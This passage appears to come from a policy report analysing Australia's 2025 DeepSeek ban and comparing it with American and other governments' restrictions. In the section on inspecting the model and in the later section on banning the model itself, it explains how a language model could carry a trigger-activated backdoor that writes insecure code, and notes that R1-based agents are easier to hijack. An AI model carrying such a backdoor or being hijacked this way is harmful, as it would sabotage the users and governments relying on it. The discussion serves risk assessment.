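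The commerce ministry came a little closer to answering the concern about data. It cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law, and said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. The Chinese laws protect people's data in many situations, but the ministry did not say that they override a demand from the intelligence services. South Korea's regulator had found that DeepSeek sent users' data abroad without proper consent.

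### Can outsiders inspect the model?

Some objections from Australian critics, who had no stake in defending Beijing, are harder to dismiss. Van den Hengel, the Adelaide researcher who distinguished the app from the model, told Scimex that governments had banned the app because it came from China, "not because of anything particular that it does". He said that anyone can download and examine the model, and that if its code did anything unethical, people would have found it by now.

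He is largely right about the app's origin, but its origin is hard to separate from its behaviour. Chatbots ordinarily send prompts to their developers, and DeepSeek's origin makes this risky.

His point about inspection holds for ordinary software but only partly for a language model. A hidden instruction to copy files would probably stand out in R1's code, but nobody can read the weights in that way. A developer could in principle train a model to write software with a security hole only when a particular word appears in the prompt, which researchers call a backdoor. Testers would find it only if they happened to try the right word or noticed the bad output. Suranga Seneviratne, a security researcher at the University of Sydney, listed possible backdoors among the known risks of language models in the university's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025).

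Seneviratne was talking about language models in general and did not say that R1 has a backdoor. The weights of American open-weight models are just as hard to read. So van den Hengel's argument gives some reassurance about R1's code but much less about its weights. An agency that runs the model locally should therefore check its output before relying on it.

His colleagues at other universities were mostly less critical of the ban. Jonathan Kummerfeld at Sydney called it prudent because the government cannot control what happens to data given to the chatbot, but he thought Australia could use DeepSeek's scientific discoveries to build its own systems. Uri Gal warned that open code does not guarantee that user data stays in Australia, which is true of the app but not of local deployment. Seneviratne, like Narang at Tenable, thought a complete ban would be hard to enforce, but added that the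 resulting risk might be low.

### Engagement instead of a ban

In *DeepSeek ban puts Australia at tech crossroads*, James Birt of Bond University argued that the government should focus on whether a company uses data fairly and transparently, rather than on where it is based. He wanted Australia to treat DeepSeek as a chance to help set international standards, with public forums, clearer rules on data, and partnerships between government, universities and business. He also favoured processing data on site, which he thought could help remote clinics and farms. Bond University's *Australia should embrace DeepSeek as an opportunity to lead* (2025) describes a second article in which he accepted that concerns about privacy and foreign influence were valid, but warned that outright blocking could leave Australia on the sidelines.

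Most of this programme is compatible with the order. Officials can help to write international standards without having DeepSeek on their phones, and the order did not stop universities or companies from working with the model. Birt did not explain how an Australian standard could protect a document already on a server in China, where Chinese law would apply. Processing documents on site would protect them, and the order probably allows that already. Cori Stewart, who heads a robotics centre in Queensland, made a more practical argument, telling Scimex that Australians could use DeepSeek safely on their own computers or through trusted cloud providers operating in Australia. A cautious agency would probably avoid the cloud option under the present rules, so she has identified a real drawback.

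Haiqing Yu of RMIT University accepted the security concern but thought the ban's significance lay in "virtue signalling" and in Australia's commitment to its American alliance. Charlton had insisted that it was "absolutely not a symbolic move". The ban did have practical effects, but Foster wrote openly about signalling in the Kaspersky direction. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University thought the DeepSeek ban also encouraged the public to go back to American chatbots. He wanted Australia to invest in its own AI instead of depending on either country.

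### Was the approach "country-agnostic"?

De Silva also said that the bans on both TikTok and DeepSeek implied the country of origin, whatever the government claimed. The Global Times, van den Hengel and Bassi doubted Burke's "country-agnostic" description too. The Global Times saw prejudice, but Bassi told Packham that Australia had good reason to treat Chinese applications differently.

Foster's reasoning depended on DeepSeek's Chinese origin, so Burke was wrong if he meant that origin played no part. He may have meant that the government would apply the same test to a company from any country. The ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, supports that reading. Tech Monitor reported that the government objected to Kaspersky's data collection and its obligations under foreign law, which is nearly the same case as the one against DeepSeek. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling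 5 Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Products and Services* attributes to the federal government a fear of "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage".

Kaspersky is an easy case, though, because Australia trusts the Russian government no more than the Chinese government. The three products publicly named on the deny list in October 2025 all came from companies with Chinese or Russian roots. A direction in February 2026 concerned an American company, Cisco, but it required agencies to update vulnerable networking systems and check them for intrusions, according to the Department of Home Affairs. Agencies could keep the equipment. The distinction is sensible because an update can repair a software flaw but cannot change a company's legal duties to its government. For the same reason, the Cisco direction is little evidence of how Australia would treat an American company whose government might demand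 its data.

The treatment of American chatbots would be a better test of whether the rule is country-agnostic. Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney said government data should not be stored offshore, whether in China or elsewhere, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales advised against typing sensitive information into any chatbot, American or Chinese. A country-agnostic rule would look like theirs. Dana McKay of RMIT thought OpenAI was probably collecting similar information, but she gave Scimex the best reason for treating it differently from DeepSeek. She said Australia can regulate the data practices of American companies but has to rely on diplomacy with Chinese ones. This slightly overstates the difference, because Australian regulation would not stop every American demand for data. Australia's alliance with the United States makes such demands less worrying, but relying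 on the alliance means judging companies by their country.

Burke could have said that the government considers what a company's home state can force it to do and how far Australia trusts that state. This would have described the bans more accurately than "country-agnostic". But it would also have meant criticising China directly, at a time when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese counted better relations with Beijing among his main achievements.

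## The case for a wider ban, and where other governments drew the line

Some Australians thought the ban was too narrow. The day after the order, James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, told Packham that if DeepSeek posed a risk for officials, it was "hardly safe for critical infrastructure either". He pointed out that Australia's intelligence agencies had publicly accused the Chinese government and its proxies of scanning infrastructure networks for weaknesses to use in future sabotage. Bassi, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), asked the government to explain its reasoning. He could see an argument that officials' messages interest Beijing more than other people's, but he did not see how that argument applied to equipment inside vital public assets.

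On 5 February the government briefed infrastructure operators in its Trusted Information Sharing Network and strongly encouraged them to act as the agencies had, but it chose not to use its powers under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to compel them. Charlton, the cyber security envoy, came closest to giving a reason. InnovationAus reported that he told the ABC the government did not want to expose its own systems to such apps, and called that exposure "the main source of the risk". That is a good reason to start with government systems, but it doesn't explain why a power company's systems should matter less.

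Paterson's argument about sabotage has a gap, because a chatbot on an office laptop normally has no connection to a power station's controls. But an engineer might paste a fault report or network diagram into the chatbot, and either would be useful to a saboteur. Foster's concern about data therefore applies almost as well to an electricity company's office computers as to a government department's.

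Banning DeepSeek's chatbot would do little about the risks of Chinese AI built into other products. The Strategist's *DeepSeek may be cheap AI, but Australian companies should beware* (2025), which ASPI published four days before the ban, lists Chinese AI-enabled technology already used in Australia, including solar inverters, port cranes and industrial controls in power stations and waterworks. A cheap, capable model could make such products more competitive and so more common, and companies from other countries might build DeepSeek's model into theirs. The article also raises the possibility that DeepSeek could be told to alter embedded code or cut off access. A cut-off would hurt only customers who rely on DeepSeek's online service, since a downloaded copy keeps working. The article recommends using Australia's existing process for reviewing foreign ownership and influence among technology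 suppliers.

Paterson said the minister had all the powers he needed. The Act lets the minister direct operators, but this power is poorly suited to a quick ban on one app. He must direct operators individually, and only after obtaining an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and trying to negotiate in good faith. Encouragement was faster, but operators, unlike agencies, did not have to report back to Home Affairs, so the government might not know who had ignored its advice. Paterson and Bassi seem to be right about office computers, where a ban would have placed very little burden on operators.

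### A rule for all Chinese technology

Alastair MacGibbon of CyberCX proposed the widest ban, telling Packham that the government should extend it to infrastructure operators and the wider business community. He also said the government should stop playing "whack-a-mole" with each new Chinese product and act against all software and devices "connected or controlled" by China. His argument was partly commercial, as business leaders had told him they wanted direction because nobody wants to invest in a technology that is later banned.

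Foster's reasoning partly supports him. Chinese intelligence law applies to every Chinese company, and the direction against DeepSeek did not cover Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen. The deny list of October 2025 lets Home Affairs add products faster, but someone still has to name each one.

The word "connected" is ambiguous, since it could refer to a Chinese owner, a Chinese factory or a single Chinese part. MacGibbon included internet-connected Chinese cars and said someone could turn off their overload protections "so the cars explode", though he gave no example of this happening. Removing a free app from a phone costs almost nothing, while replacing a country's solar inverters would cost a great deal. A rule covering both would either be very expensive or need so many exemptions that officials would again be judging products individually. CyberCX, which sells security services, had itself been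 more cautious in its written advisory before the ban.

The United States has come closer to MacGibbon's rule, one category of equipment at a time. Its communications regulator banned imports of all new models of Chinese drones in December 2025 and has done the same for new Chinese-made consumer routers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Limiting a ban to new models avoids the cost of removing old equipment but leaves that equipment in use for years.

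### What other governments covered

Packham wrote that Taiwan, Italy and Texas had imposed "similar bans" in the days before Australia's. Only the Texan one was much like it.

| Date | Who acted | What the measure covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Government agencies and critical infrastructure |
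| 31 January 2025 | Governor of Texas | State government devices |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia's Home Affairs secretary | Federal departments and agencies |
| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Government computers |
| 10 February 2025 | Governor of New York | State government devices and networks |
| 11 February 2025 | Governor of Virginia | State government devices and networks |
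| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies' systems and purchases, including other companies' products developed using DeepSeek |

Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Press lists often wrongly include this order as a device ban. The order protected the public, whom Australia only advised to be careful. But DeepSeek, a company in China, denied being subject to it, whereas the agencies Foster instructed had to obey her. The order also did not apply to a copy of R1 running on an Italian company's own computers, because DeepSeek processes no data there.

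Taiwan did roughly what Paterson wanted. Its ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, saying the service endangered national information security. Taiwan's example shows that a government could include infrastructure from the start, but it doesn't settle what Australia should have done, because Taiwan faces a more direct threat from Beijing.

The South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). These blocks were separate from the privacy regulator's investigation, which concerned the public.

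Most American measures in 2025 resembled Australia's. Virginia's order applied to devices the state owned or leased and to its networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. A network rule also covers an employee's own phone on the office wi-fi. The governor cited possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data and the ease of jailbreaking the model. Farrell (2026) reported in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that New York's reasons included censorship as well as privacy. Tennessee and the US Department of Commerce also banned DeepSeek from government devices.

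Most of these lists include the US Navy, probably wrongly. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Navy warned its personnel against DeepSeek in January 2025 but later clarified that the warning reflected existing limits on using any public generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work. Those limits are close to the country-neutral rule that Riemer and Walsh favoured in Australia.

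The US House of Representatives treated an American product more flexibly. In April 2024 it banned Microsoft's Copilot because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services, and in September 2025 it announced it would introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections. A contract could fix most of the House's concerns about Copilot, but it could not release DeepSeek from Chinese intelligence law.

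### The American order of July 2026

The US federal government moved much more slowly than these states. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices on 7 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). But the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek until 24 July 2026, almost eighteen months after Foster's direction. DHS did not publish the order until 19 October, whereas the Australian government announced its ban immediately.

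DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law created a council of officials from Justice, Defense, Commerce and other departments, chaired by an official from the White House budget office, according to an official notice on GovInfo. The council can recommend that agencies remove a product or stop buying from a supplier, and DHS can turn a recommendation into an order for civilian agencies. The Director of National Intelligence's office issued the first public order under the law in September 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). That order covered the intelligence agencies and targeted Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland.

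Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a US order that required agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchasing, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies also had to remove DeepSeek products from their systems or seek an exception. Both requirements cover "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems or to those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, and private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

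US federal rules published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, require private bodies to remove a product only if an order applies to them as contractors or subcontractors. Woollacott (2026) reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the DeepSeek order does. The law firm PilieroMazza explained in *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* that contractors may not supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract, and must check the government's contracting website for new orders. According to the National Law Review, clauses setting out these duties have been required in all new federal contracts since December 2023, so DHS did not need to negotiate them again for DeepSeek.

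An agency had 60 days to request an exception in writing. The request needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of the agency's mission, and had to describe any other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides. The test is about as strict as Australia's, but an American agency could argue that it could not do its job without a product, while Foster's direction allowed exceptions only for national security and regulatory work. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) noted that the 60 days, counted from 24 July, ended in late September, almost four weeks before DHS published the order. A company selling software built on DeepSeek could therefore have lost its chance to support a customer's request without knowing that the order existed.

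DHS gave much the same reasons as Foster, at greater length. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the intelligence services have "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. Farrell described this as authority over American government infrastructure, which is a different and more alarming claim. DHS warned that accounts on DeepSeek's own service collect personal information and may "digitally fingerprint" users (identify them from details of their devices). It thought prompts from officials or suppliers could give China useful intelligence about Americans and government programmes. It added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

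DHS published mostly familiar evidence for this. The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and NowSecure's test of the iPhone app, among other sources. DHS also reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", but appears to have published neither. It did not allege that anyone had breached federal data or that Chinese authorities had obtained any. After eighteen months, the American government had therefore made the same kind of public case as Australia's, based on what China could do.

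### Should a ban reach the model itself?

The two orders differ most over products that contain a DeepSeek model but send no data to DeepSeek. Suppose an American company sells an agency a program that sorts letters from the public, using a copy of R1 in a data centre in Ohio. Blocking DeepSeek's app and website would not affect this program, but under the American order the agency must remove it. Australia's position is less clear, but if the reported wording of the federal deny list is read literally, Australia adopted the wider rule nine months before the United States.

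Removing the letter-sorting program would not keep any data from China, because DeepSeek never had the letters. The case for removal must therefore depend on the model's behaviour, and DHS's published argument on that point is thin. NowSecure tested the iPhone app, so its findings don't show how a copy of the model in Ohio behaves, and DHS wrote only that the models "may" contain malware.

CAISI's finding that agents built on R1 are easier to hijack gives a better reason, at least if the agent can open files and send replies. But this is a reason to ban any model that fails the security tests, including an American one, and it would not cover a future DeepSeek model that passed. An agency worried about hijacking would do better to set a security standard for every model.

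Tests could easily miss a planted backdoor, however, and only a rule based on who made the model removes that risk. The value of the wider American ban therefore depends largely on how likely a backdoor seems and how much damage it could do. The likely harm is small if the model sorts letters, but if it writes code for a tax system or helps run an electricity grid, a government with a good substitute could reasonably refuse it on suspicion alone. The Strategist's article similarly suggests that essential parts of a power station or grid might need more protection than an isolated environment gives.

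The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is also unclear. It clearly covers a program that runs R1. It probably also covers products based on the versions of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and released. Woollacott described the ban as covering any technology built "with the aid of" DeepSeek's models, which could include ordinary software whose programmers had asked DeepSeek for help with the code, even if the finished product contained no AI. An agency could almost never check for such help, and it seems unlikely that DHS intended to forbid it.

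Even clear uses of DeepSeek are hard to detect. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor traffic and watch for data leaving their systems until they had finished removing DeepSeek. Those precautions help against DeepSeek's own service, but a model running in an agency's building or a supplier's data centre need not contact DeepSeek. A scan could recognise the official weights by comparing them with the published files, but it would probably miss a copy that someone had compressed or trained further, because either process changes the weights. Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't help much either, since a supplier can tell it to give another name. For similar reasons, Capital Brief thought a total ban in Australia could be far harder to enforce than the one on TikTok.

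The American rule therefore depends mainly on suppliers telling the truth. TechSpot noted that agencies now have to consider what powers the software they buy. A large contractor with a lot of federal business has good reason to answer honestly but may not know what a small subcontractor has used. The contract clause is also unclear about what counts as "use". An employee who drafts a report for an agency with a DeepSeek-based assistant is presumably using it in performing the contract, while a colleague who uses it for the company's own advertising presumably isn't.

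A department that buys a product containing DeepSeek's R1 model may never find out. Australia could get much of the benefit of a wider ban by requiring suppliers to disclose which models their products use and where those models run. Agencies could then refuse DeepSeek's models in sensitive systems and allow them for simple tasks on isolated machines. Some suppliers would still give wrong answers, but the government could enforce the requirement through their contracts.
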